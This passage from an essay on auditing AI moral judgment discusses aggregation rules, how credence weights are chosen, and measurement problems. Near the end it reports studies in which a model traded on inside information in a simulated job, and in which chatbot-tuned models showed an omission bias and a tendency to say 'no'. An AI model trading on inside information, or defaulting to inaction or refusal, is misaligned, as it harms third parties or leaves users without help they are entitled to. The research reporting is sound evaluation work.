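Their most important example for an audit concerns Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Each cell gives the utilitarian score first, then the commonsense score.

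| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under utilitarianism, the killing matters little and the donation matters a lot, while the reverse is true under commonsense morality. If Jenny treats both choices as a single decision, the formula's top-ranked option is to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. The utilitarian delegates have in effect traded their vote on the killing for control of the money.

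If she takes the choices separately, there is nothing to trade, and under the formula she tosses a coin for each. She then has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both theories.

The formula's verdict depends on how much one includes in a decision, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a problem of small worlds. The only non-arbitrary boundary seems to be a whole lifetime of choices, which nobody could work through. Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma for their parliament. If it makes narrow decisions separately, the resulting series of choices can be one that every theory ranks below an available alternative, but treating everything as one enormous decision gives no practical guidance. They recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

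If the scores share a scale, expected choiceworthiness gives Jenny the compromise either way. If she instead normalises the scores within each choice, both choices become ties. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, the normalised method therefore has its own small-worlds problem.

### What this means for a test

Most tests of moral judgment present their items one at a time. If the auditor convenes a separate parliament for each two-option item, the answer key is either a lottery, which makes it unclear how to score a definite answer, or whichever option the larger group of delegates prefers. Suppose Jenny's credence in utilitarianism is 51%, and her two choices appear as separate items. Under Newberry and Ord's voting rule, the key is to kill the one person and to reduce extinction risk. An AI that recommends the sensible compromise, which is to spare the one person and reduce extinction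 risk, gets the first item wrong.

The auditor could treat the whole test as one decision, but then the right answer to an item depends on the other items. Suppose a test contains Jenny's two choices and a third item. On the third item, the utilitarian answer scores 6 points higher under utilitarianism, and the opposite answer scores 4 points higher under commonsense morality. If the theories have equal weight and the disagreement point is their worst scores, the utilitarian answer wins the third item. The product of the theories' total gains is then 25 × 19 = 475, compared with 19 × 23 = 437 if the commonsense answer wins.

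If we add a fourth item, with 100 points at stake on utilitarianism and 1 on commonsense morality, the utilitarian answer wins that item. But the commonsense answer now wins the third item, even though that item hasn't changed, because 119 × 23 = 2,737 is greater than 125 × 19 = 2,375. The formula in effect derives an exchange rate from the contents of the test, as normalising over the whole test would. An AI that sees one item at a time also can't know what the delegates traded on other items.

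A more promising approach is to write items that give the delegates something to bargain over. An item could present both of Jenny's choices together, or offer three or four options, including a plausible compromise. The AI and the parliament would then face the same decision.

### Cycles and the verdict on bargaining

A parliament that considers options in pairs can produce the same circular verdicts as My Favourite Option, approving A over B, B over C and C over A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Newberry and Ord consider it a major theoretical defect, but one that is nearly unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to uncertainty about facts has at least one of three faults: it is reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, it is too timid about them, or its preferences can be inconsistent across choices.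 An auditor who switches from expected choiceworthiness to a parliament may therefore only be replacing fanaticism with circular verdicts.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt became less critical of bargaining. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, because of the small-worlds problem and bargaining's treatment of cases like James's. They thought the best reason to disagree with this judgment was bargaining's resistance to fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, they called it an open question which approach is better.

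### Theories as owners

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining by comparing it to a market instead of a parliament. Each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources, proportional to the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and can make deals with the others. If they make no deal, each spends its own share, which gives a principled disagreement point for decisions about money.

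In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is unsure whether to fund deworming pills for children abroad or soup kitchens nearby. She has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the theories share a scale, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to deworming. On the market approach, neither theory's representative can offer the other anything, so Jane splits the money 60 to 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this split intuitive, and note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna appear to distribute billions of dollars in a similar way.

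Splitting the money would be a mistake if the two causes cancelled out. If Jane instead gives equal credence to a theory on which more births are good and one on which they are bad, giving half her money to fertility treatment and half to contraception achieves nothing on either theory. Bed nets that protect children from malaria have some value on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

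The market approach can also allow more than one answer. George could save a child's life with the money he has put aside for a car. He is fairly confident in commonsense morality, which permits him to buy the car, but has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate. The commonsense representative is indifferent between spending its share on the car and giving it away. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore consider it appropriate for George to donate either everything or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view. An auditor could then accept "you may" as an answer, which is hard to derive from a ranking by expected choiceworthiness.

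Choices that can't be divided are harder for this approach. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in one that forbids it. One version of the approach gives each representative a lottery ticket, so there is a 10% chance that the person should push. Another version always selects the most likely result, which is not to push. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't choose between these versions. One of them finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

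They reply to the small-worlds problem that a decision should include every plan a person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily settle both choices at once, so she should treat them as one decision and accept the compromise. This is a reasonable answer for a person who knows what is coming, but it helps an auditor less, because an AI that receives each item in a new conversation can decide only on that item. Each item is then a separate decision, so the coin tosses return.

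### Votes without bargains

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested some of these rules in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* by training agents on small grid-based versions of the trolley problem. One of their rules, Nash voting, gives every theory the same voting budget for an episode. At each step, a program for each theory spends some of its budget on votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

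Nash voting differs from Nash bargaining in that the programs compete, each to maximize choiceworthiness under its own theory, and can't make binding deals. The results were much like majority rule. In the ordinary trolley problem, the theory with more credence determined the outcome however many people were on the track. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, so stakes had some influence.

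A version with three actions tested whether the agents could compromise. The trolley is heading for X people.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, agents trained with Nash voting never diverted the trolley. They either pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had more credence. Delegates who could make binding deals would probably do better. If credence is split evenly and ten people are on the track, a coin toss between pushing and doing nothing is worth −5.5 under utilitarianism and −2 under deontology. Diverting the trolley is worth −2 and −1, so both delegates should prefer it to the coin toss.

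Ecoffet and Lehman also tried variance voting, which equalises the variance of the theories' scores and then adds them up, weighted by credence. It diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly close, and it responded to stakes. But in another version of the problem, adding a "doomsday" button made variance voting more likely to do nothing, although neither theory ever favoured pressing the button. Adding the button did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman don't name a best rule, and suggest that the right one may depend on the theories and the setting.

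### Language models as delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a parliament of language models for open-ended questions. Each delegate has a generator that writes an answer in line with the delegate's theory, a modifier that rewrites the other delegates' answers to make them more acceptable to the delegate, and an evaluator that scores the finished answers from 0 to 1. In their example, 20 people on a desert island have to share a limited supply of food. The virtue ethicist's delegate proposes giving the food to those in need. The other two delegates then modify this answer so that it gives everyone some food, prioritises the needy and keeps the rest as a reward for productive work.

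This could produce compromises that the author of a test hadn't thought of. But if the test is multiple choice, the best compromise may not be among the options. The last step also departs from Newberry and Ord's parliament, because it multiplies each evaluator's score by the credence in its theory and picks the answer with the highest total. That total is the answer's expected choiceworthiness on a 0-to-1 scale.

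Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example moral questions and answers, with human-chosen scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers on all three theories. The loss was the sum of the squared differences between the models' scores and the human ones, so lower is better. For the baseline, the same models saw no examples and gave each answer one score for all three theories.

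| Model | Loss with one score per answer | Loss with a score for each theory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The average reduction was 57.3%, but the comparison gave the parliament an advantage because a single score can't match three different ones. For the answer that lying is acceptable to prevent greater harm, the human scores were 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. Even the best single score, 0.43, has a loss of 0.53 on that item. The baseline models also had no examples to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that these models could roughly imitate the human scores, with a typical error of 0.22 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. It didn't test bargaining, or whether a parliament reaches better verdicts than another rule.

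### The same credences under different rules

The think tank Rethink Priorities has built an online tool for comparing a moral parliament's decision rules. Users fill a parliament with worldviews, each with settings such as the importance of animals, future people and risk. The tool scores 19 hypothetical charitable projects according to each worldview, then divides a budget among the projects using the rule the user selects.

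In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities based the parliament on a 2019 survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each on global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Where the money went |
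|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects on catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across all three areas, with little for standard health projects |
| Nash bargaining | One of the widest spreads of any rule |

The worldviews, their weights and the project scores were the same each time, but an AI that recommended giving everything to shrimp welfare would be marked right under ranked-choice voting and wrong under Nash bargaining.

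Rethink Priorities' researchers also spent many hours discussing the project scores and found it difficult to agree on them. They warn that deontology in particular may not fit the tool, which represents a Kantian as someone who gives full weight to humans, none to animals, and much more to preventing harm than to providing benefits. A real Kantian might regard some projects as forbidden rather than merely low in value, and refuse to bargain over them.

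## Setting the weights and deciding who sets them

An aggregation rule turns credences into an answer key, but somebody has to choose the credences, and that choice helps determine which of the AI's answers count as mistakes. The auditor also has to decide what the numbers mean. A weight of 0.3 on deontology can mean that deontology has a 30% probability of being correct, or that 30% of some group of people are deontologists. Both kinds of number sum to 1 and fit the same formulas, so the auditor can easily swap one for the other without noticing.

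### Probabilities and shares

If a philosopher publishes a sound argument that a popular form of deontology contradicts itself, anyone who understands the argument should immediately lower their credence in the theory. But the share of people who accept the theory may not change for decades, because most of them will never hear of the argument. The share of deontologists in a city can also rise without anyone learning anything about ethics, if many deontologists move there.

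Expertise matters if the weights are probabilities, since someone who has studied the arguments may judge them better than someone who hasn't. If the weights are shares of people who hold each theory, an expert is one person among many. Fairness matters more for shares, because a survey that skips a religious minority wrongs its members whether or not their views are true. Nobody wrongs a theory by finding it improbable, which was Sepielli's objection to Lockhart's comparison between normalisation and an election. The objection is much weaker for shares, because the people who hold each theory can complain about having too little influence.

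The meaning of a low score also depends on what the weights represent. If they are probabilities, a low score means that a conscientious person with those credences would not have preferred the answer. If they are shares, it means that the answer departs from a compromise among the people counted, which could happen because the AI is right and most people are wrong.

The share of people who favour a theory can be evidence for the probability that it is true, but the two numbers will rarely match. Suppose that one of two theories is true and that 100 people judge between them independently, each with a 55% chance of being right. If 60 people choose one theory and 40 the other, an observer who started out evenly split should become about 98% confident in the more popular theory, because the odds in its favour are (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. If each person had only a 50% chance of being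 right, the same vote should leave the observer's confidence at 50%.

Headcounts also ignore how sure people are. Suppose everyone in one town has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, while in another town 60% of people are certain of utilitarianism and 40% are certain of deontology. The average credence in utilitarianism is 60% in both towns, but a survey that asks people which theory they accept will probably report 100% support for it in the first and 60% in the second.

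### How papers on AI mix the two

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* first describes credences as the beliefs of an agent or its designer. It then suggests that the designer could set them by surveying stakeholders. That changes what the credences represent, since stakeholders' opinions can differ from the designer's beliefs. The paper later treats a theory's credence as the fraction of an imaginary electorate that favours it, but only to explain a voting rule.

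*Computer Says I Don't Know* explicitly redefines credence, originally the probability that a theory is correct, as the share of the population that adheres to the theory, or equivalently the chance that a randomly chosen person does. It calls the two meanings congruent. Both are probabilities, but the chance that a random person is a utilitarian is not the chance that utilitarianism is true. *Accounting for Context* also uses credences as a proxy for the share of a group that favours each theory, and adds in a footnote that they may instead express one person's confidence.

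The confusion may come from the reasons for building morally uncertain machines. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* reports two reasons from Bogosian, which call for different weights. The first is that moral disagreement makes cooperation difficult, which supports weighting theories in proportion to people's views. The second is that a machine might be built on the wrong theory, which supports weighting each theory by the probability that it is correct. A designer who accepts both reasons needs either two sets of weights or an argument that one set can serve both purposes.

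### The auditor or the developer

The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to choose the weights. The auditor has to defend the result anyway and can give a reason for each number. If the auditor publishes every theory's verdict on every case, critics who prefer other weights can recompute the score.

Without that openness, nobody can contest the weights, and the auditor can pick them to get a particular result. In the comparison of GPT-5, Claude and Qwen on 14 moral criteria, giving deontology a credence of 0.8 made Claude and Qwen swap places. An auditor who had already seen the models' scores could have chosen which of the two ranked higher. Equal weights also involve a choice, because they depend on how finely the auditor has divided the theories. It is safer to fix the weights, and write down the reasons for them, before collecting any answers.

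The developer may know better what the AI is for, but also has a stake in the score. Suppose a test contains 100 two-option cases on which deontology and utilitarianism disagree, and the AI gives the deontological answer in 70 of them. If the answer key follows whichever theory has more weight, the AI scores 30 when deontology's weight is 0.49 and 70 when it is 0.51. A developer who controlled the weights could therefore more than double the score with that small shift, without changing the AI.

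A developer can reasonably use weights it chose itself to check whether training produced the moral outlook it intended. But if the score is meant to reassure others, the developer should be able to argue for particular weights, as any critic can, but not set them.

### Professional philosophers

If the weights are supposed to be probabilities, it makes sense to ask people who study the theories. The largest source of data is the PhilPapers Survey, most recently held in 2020. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results in detail. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

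One question asked respondents to choose between deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics. They could accept a view or lean towards it. They could also judge each view separately and endorse more than one, as about 15% did, or write in an alternative. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, which breaks down the answers to another question, lists further options, such as calling the question too unclear, denying that there is a fact of the matter, or being undecided.

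The percentages below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and cover the 1,741 people who answered the question on normative ethics. The last two columns rescale them so the three weights sum to 1.

| Theory | Endorsed, alone or with others | Endorsed alone | Weight with combined answers | Weight without combined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% | 0.322 | 0.298 |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% | 0.307 | 0.324 |
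| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% | 0.371 | 0.378 |

The first column of percentages adds up to 99.6% only by coincidence, so it isn't a ready-made set of weights. It counts people with combined views two or three times and leaves out the 18% or so who endorsed none of the three theories.

Deontology is ahead of consequentialism if the auditor includes combined answers and behind it otherwise. This small difference can matter when the auditor has left virtue ethics' verdict blank and the other two theories decide. If the scoring rule simply adds up the credence on each side, including combined answers reverses the correct verdict in every such case where the two theories disagree. Someone who endorses both theories has told us something about their credences, which is a reason to include combined answers, although counting one endorsement for each theory is a crude way to record it.

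The survey also measures support for broad theories, while a mixture needs specific versions of them. Only 13.3% of philosophers said that one shouldn't divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but 19.7% endorsed deontology alone. Even if everyone in the first group were also in the second, about a third of these deontologists must have given another answer. An auditor who gave all of deontology's weight to an absolute ban on killing would misrepresent many of them.

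Some philosophers might reject any answer key built from theories. Of the 984 people who answered an optional question, 34% accepted or leaned towards moral particularism, which denies that moral judgment depends on general principles. A particularist could judge every case in the test and still have no theory to contribute to the mixture.

Philosophers' opinions also may not be good evidence. Bourget and Chalmers say these opinions might offer guidance if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, but they think it is unclear whether it does, so they don't claim that their survey offers such guidance. The opinions aren't independent either, because philosophers read the same books and learn from one another. The 558 people who endorsed deontology, alone or with other views, therefore provide much less evidence than 558 separate investigations would.

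Other evidence against deferring to philosophers is weaker than it looks. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight moral issues, including voting, charitable giving and answering students' emails. The ethicists had stricter views on some issues but didn't behave significantly better on any of them. But people can know what is right and fail to do it. Philosophers are also notoriously reluctant to defer to each other, as the philosopher Lewis Ross notes in the abstract quoted in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026). That may be reasonable when they can check a colleague's argument, but an auditor who can't check it has more reason to defer.

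Treated as shares, the figures represent only a fairly narrow group of philosophers. Of the people invited, 6,112 worked in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the rest had published in English. The survey included no questions from non-Western traditions, because Bourget and Chalmers couldn't find any that suited the format and were familiar enough to respondents. An auditor who wants to include Confucian ethics in the mixture has to find its weight elsewhere. Anyone can check or reanalyse the published percentages, but people outside the profession can't change them.

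### The people the AI affects

The main argument for asking the public is fairness. People who have to live with an AI's moral judgments have a claim to influence the standard for those judgments, even if they have never read any ethics. But most of them don't think of themselves as holding an ethical theory, so a question like the one in the PhilPapers Survey would mean little to them.

In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus avoid this problem by estimating weights from people's choices. Their data came from a 2017 experiment with 99 people, roughly representative of regular car commuters in the Netherlands. Each person supported or opposed each of 16 transport policies, making 1,584 choices in total. Each policy raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year, and the 16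 policies covered every combination of these changes.

The researchers then used a latent class model to look for classes of like-minded commuters, without specifying in advance who belongs to which. They estimated how large each class is and how much its members care about each consequence by finding the values that make the observed choices most likely. In the table, a more negative number means a stronger dislike of an increase in that consequence.

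| Class | Share | Car tax | Travel time | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Want-it-alls | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

For the financially driven class, tax was the only consequence with a statistically significant effect. Giving this view a weight of 14% represents the commuters fairly if the weights are shares, but if they are probabilities, it means a 14% chance that a €300 change in car tax matters far more morally than about five deaths, which hardly anyone believes. The commuters were probably thinking partly of their own taxes and journeys, since the policies would have applied to them. Martinho and colleagues don't identify the classes with moral theories such as deontology or consequentialism, but they treat each class's preferences as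 its morality.

Martinho and colleagues compared two imaginary AI systems to see whether moral uncertainty made a difference. The "morally certain" one used a single set of preferences fitted to everyone, and the "morally uncertain" one averaged the three classes' scores, weighted by each class's share. Both ranked the 16 original policies in the same order. They chose differently in 85 (1.7%) of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies. In one of these pairs, the certain system chose a policy that saved time but was less safe, and the uncertain one chose a safer but more expensive policy. The researchers take such cases as a sign that moral uncertainty is worth capturing.

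A simpler explanation for why the systems disagreed so rarely is that the uncertain system is equivalent to a certain one with slightly different preferences. Every class scores a policy by multiplying its consequences by fixed numbers and adding up the results, and a weighted average of three such formulas is another formula of the same kind. Based on the published scores, injuries get 33% of the total weight in both systems, while tax gets 28% in the uncertain system and 29% in the certain one, deaths 25% and 23%, and travel time 14% and 15%. A mixture would differ more from a single set of preferences if some class refused to trade lives for any amount of money, or if the system used another aggregation rule.

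The analysts also had more influence on the weights than the method suggests. A standard statistical criterion favoured at least four classes, but Martinho and colleagues chose three because they judged that more would be too hard to interpret. The common-scale problem also arises here in a different form. In models of this kind, people who choose more consistently tend to get larger scores, so averaging the raw scores gives consistent classes more influence than their size warrants.

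A commuter who wanted to contest these weights could ask for a larger sample, or for the views of the cyclists and pedestrians whom cars also injure. Objecting to the classes themselves would be harder, because nobody joined the "Efficient" class or agreed to its description, and a member can't point to a principle that the model got wrong.

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* points out that an artificial agent can only use ethical views that someone has formalized, so people with holistic attitudes, who don't judge a situation by breaking it into features, may not be represented in a machine's moral parliament. It also warns that some minorities may be overrepresented in the data. Animals and future generations can't answer a survey, although their interests matter under several theories in a typical mixture.

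When an AI advises one person, that person's weights may be the most relevant. *Accounting for Context* describes a hypothetical travel assistant helping Sally choose between Malaga and Lanzarote. After seeing the carbon footprints, she prefers Malaga. The assistant reminds her that she usually looks for good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote, and she replies that sustainability matters more this time. An auditor could score the advice against the priorities Sally settles on. But the assistant chose what to remind her of, so the audited system would have helped to set the weights.

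### The moral judge itself

A language model is trained on far more writing about ethics than any survey respondent has read, and asking it for weights costs almost no money. *AMULED*, a method for training agents under moral uncertainty, uses language models to represent "moral clusters". For each cluster, a model rates how good each action is, and a rule such as a majority vote combines the ratings. A majority vote counts every cluster equally, so whoever chooses the clusters also sets the weights.

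In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) leave more to the model. They wrote a list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, sorted into six dimensions that include ethical theories, value systems and moral uncertainty. A model can therefore choose how to handle its uncertainty as well as which theories to consult. For each dilemma, the model first picks the grounds it considers relevant, then reasons from them in the user's language. It doesn't assign credences, but the theories it leaves out don't affect its answer.

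The choices were only moderately stable. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.468 when the same model repeated the selection with different random seeds, and 0.259 between different models. They reasonably conclude that the selections aren't random. But an auditor who let a model choose the theories could get a different answer key by running it again, and would be even more likely to if they switched models.

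The language of the question also matters. In one example, the model chose first-principles reasoning when the situation was presented in English and contractarianism when it was presented in Korean. Including a ground called probabilistic moral uncertainty raised a trained model's score by 9.6 points in English, more than any other ground did, but the moral uncertainty dimension as a whole lowered scores in Korean and Chinese. Lee and colleagues connect this with a Confucian emphasis on definite obligations. They may be right, but they calculated each effect only on the dilemmas for which the model had picked that ground, so the English and Korean figures may be based on different dilemmas.

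In the main test, each dilemma comes with a character whose values determine the correct answer, so a high score means that the model worked out what this character would think. The scores don't show which way of handling uncertainty is morally better. In one dilemma, an Oregon fire chief has let his crew take wood from felled trees for personal use. The character assigned to this dilemma cares about both ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer to whether punishing the chief is acceptable is "ambiguous". The model picked ten grounds, explicitly used only two of them, and answered "yes".

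As that example suggests, models may report a weight for a theory, such as care ethics, and then reach a verdict without using it at all. In a sample of 20 English cases, the model used 52% of the grounds it had picked, rising to 61% after training.

If the model under audit supplies the weights, the score can't show that its moral outlook is mistaken, because a model that gave all its weight to a terrible theory and followed it faithfully would get full marks. The score can still show whether the model's verdicts fit its stated credences. For this check, the auditor should collect the credences before showing the model the cases, so that it can't adjust them to match its answers. A different model would be a more independent source of weights, but the two may share mistakes if they learned from similar text. People affected by the result would also find it hard to contest a model's weights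 if it gave no reasons for them, or gave reasons that didn't determine them.

### Weights that change with the situation

Whoever sets the weights may also have to decide whether they should stay fixed. In *Accounting for Context*, Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil argue against fixed weights, because some theories are harder to apply well in some situations. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two fires. The country is under military blockade, and one fire is in a room containing scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, while the other is in a room with an unconscious patient.

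Utilitarianism favours the left room only because the robot predicts that the blockade will last, and its small processor makes that prediction unreliable. Deontology favours the right room because someone there is in immediate danger regardless of the blockade. Szabo and Modgil therefore lower utilitarianism's weight when the robot evaluates the left room and leave it unchanged for the right room. One of their methods multiplies each theory's credence by a reliability factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, a factor of 0.1 for utilitarianism in the left room gives 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

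Using different weights for two options in the same choice has a strange consequence. Szabo and Modgil replace deontology with two-level utilitarianism, which follows useful general rules where they apply and calculates consequences where they don't. Its rule about saving lives covers the right room, so the robot's weak processor doesn't affect the theory's evaluation there. The processor makes the other three evaluations equally unreliable, so the two-level theory's weight rises for the right room only.

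| | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room above the right, but the robot goes to the right room when it follows the mixture. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can violate the principle under both adjustment methods they consider.

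They think the violation is acceptable because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They illustrate this with a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley. By their account, every department admitted a higher proportion of women than men, but the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

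The arithmetic is the same because both reversals come from comparing two averages that use different weights. If the robot uses the same weights for both rooms, whatever they are, the left room wins by exactly 1, since each theory puts it ahead by 1. For example, it wins by 2.2 to 1.2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and by 3.61 to 2.61 with weights of 0.13 and 0.87.

But the comparison doesn't justify the robot's choice. At Berkeley, the different weights were facts about where men and women had applied. The usual lesson is that someone who wants to know whether departments favoured men should look at each department, because the total can mislead. By that reasoning, the robot should look at each theory, and both favour the left room.

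The reversal also depends on where the two-level theory's scale puts zero. Subtracting 3 from both of its scores leaves its preferences and the gap between the rooms unchanged. The left room then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the right room scores 0, and the paradox disappears. Such a shift can't change the winner when all options share one set of weights, but it can when each option has its own, so the auditor would need the theories to share a zero as well as a unit.

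It isn't clear that the weights should have changed. A slow processor doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true or reduce the number of utilitarians in the population. The robot is unsure about the blockade, which is a matter of fact, and it can include that uncertainty in each theory's score. If it thinks the blockade will probably end soon, the insulin is worth less under both theories. The two-level theory might then favour the patient, and the theories would no longer be unanimous.

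Szabo and Modgil have a better case if a weight instead means how far people want a machine to rely on a theory in a given situation. People who endorse utilitarian reasoning in answer to a simple survey question might well not want a small robot to attempt it in a fire. The direct way to find out is to ask them about that situation.

Adjustable weights also raise again the question of who controls them in an audit. Szabo and Modgil prove that, for any starting credences and any target credences, some set of contextual factors will turn the first into the second, separately for each option. An auditor or developer who may decide after the fact which factors applied to a case can therefore put almost any answer in the answer key without changing the published weights.

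## Measuring what the AI judges

Once the answer key is ready, the auditor must find out which option the moral judge favours in each case. Asking once isn't enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. If a judge recommends lying in 60 of 100 runs, an auditor who asks only once still has a 40% chance of recording honesty as its verdict, so the mark depends on luck. Answers that change with the wording are harder to catch, because repeating the same question doesn't reveal them.

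### Ways of asking the same question

Repeating a question under identical conditions shows how often each answer comes up. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes the answers nearly identical, but an auditor who does this may be measuring behaviour that users never see. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put models in a simulated job that gave them a chance to trade on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at temperature 0.6.

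A model's judgment can also depend on how the test presents the options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgments could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Showing the options in both orders is a simple check for order effects, but the auditor should keep the two sets of results separate, because averaging them would make a judge that always picks the first option look evenly split.

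How the auditor collects the answer may matter even more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compares changes to a story with changes to the procedure, such as asking for the verdict before or after the explanation. Across four models, judgments were fairly stable under superficial edits but very sensitive to the story's point of view. Changes to the procedure reversed the most verdicts.

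In *OMIT the Action*, for example, asking models to state a moral principle and then apply it reduced their average omission bias. Asking for a tentative answer, then arguments against it, then a final answer increased it. The researchers suspect that models tend towards inaction when unsure, and rationalise it once they have committed to it.

### Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people in three studies and looks for the source of the differences in a fourth. The models either advised someone facing a dilemma or answered as if they were that person.

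The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. The study tested four models, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

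In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, usually preferring to do nothing. Dolan reports that this was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* shows roughly how large the omission bias is, using questions about helping others, such as one about a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. The gap of almost 50 points reflects this bias, while the average of about 75% suggests that the models were also more altruistic than people.

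The second study, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also found a new bias in most of the models, which, unlike people, tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports a sample of 490 and GPT-4o as the exception among the models.

The third study found both biases in responses to everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, this time with 491 people for comparison. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

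The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning had neither, and nor did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. If so, an auditor can't assume that a new model has the same biases, because companies keep changing that training.

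### Telling the two biases apart

Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate needs help. Doing nothing means staying on the call. If you are instead already helping your roommate when the call is about to start, doing nothing means continuing to help. Asking about each situation in two ways gives four questions, and the table shows how three imaginary judges would answer them.

| Situation | Question | Judge that always says "no" | Judge that always prefers inaction | Judge that always prefers helping |
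|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | No | No | Yes |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | No | Yes | Yes |

The judge that always says "no" contradicts itself, since it tells someone on the call not to leave and also not to stay. This is an error on any plausible ethical theory. Theories disagree about whether to help, but none makes the right choice depend on which option the question mentions.

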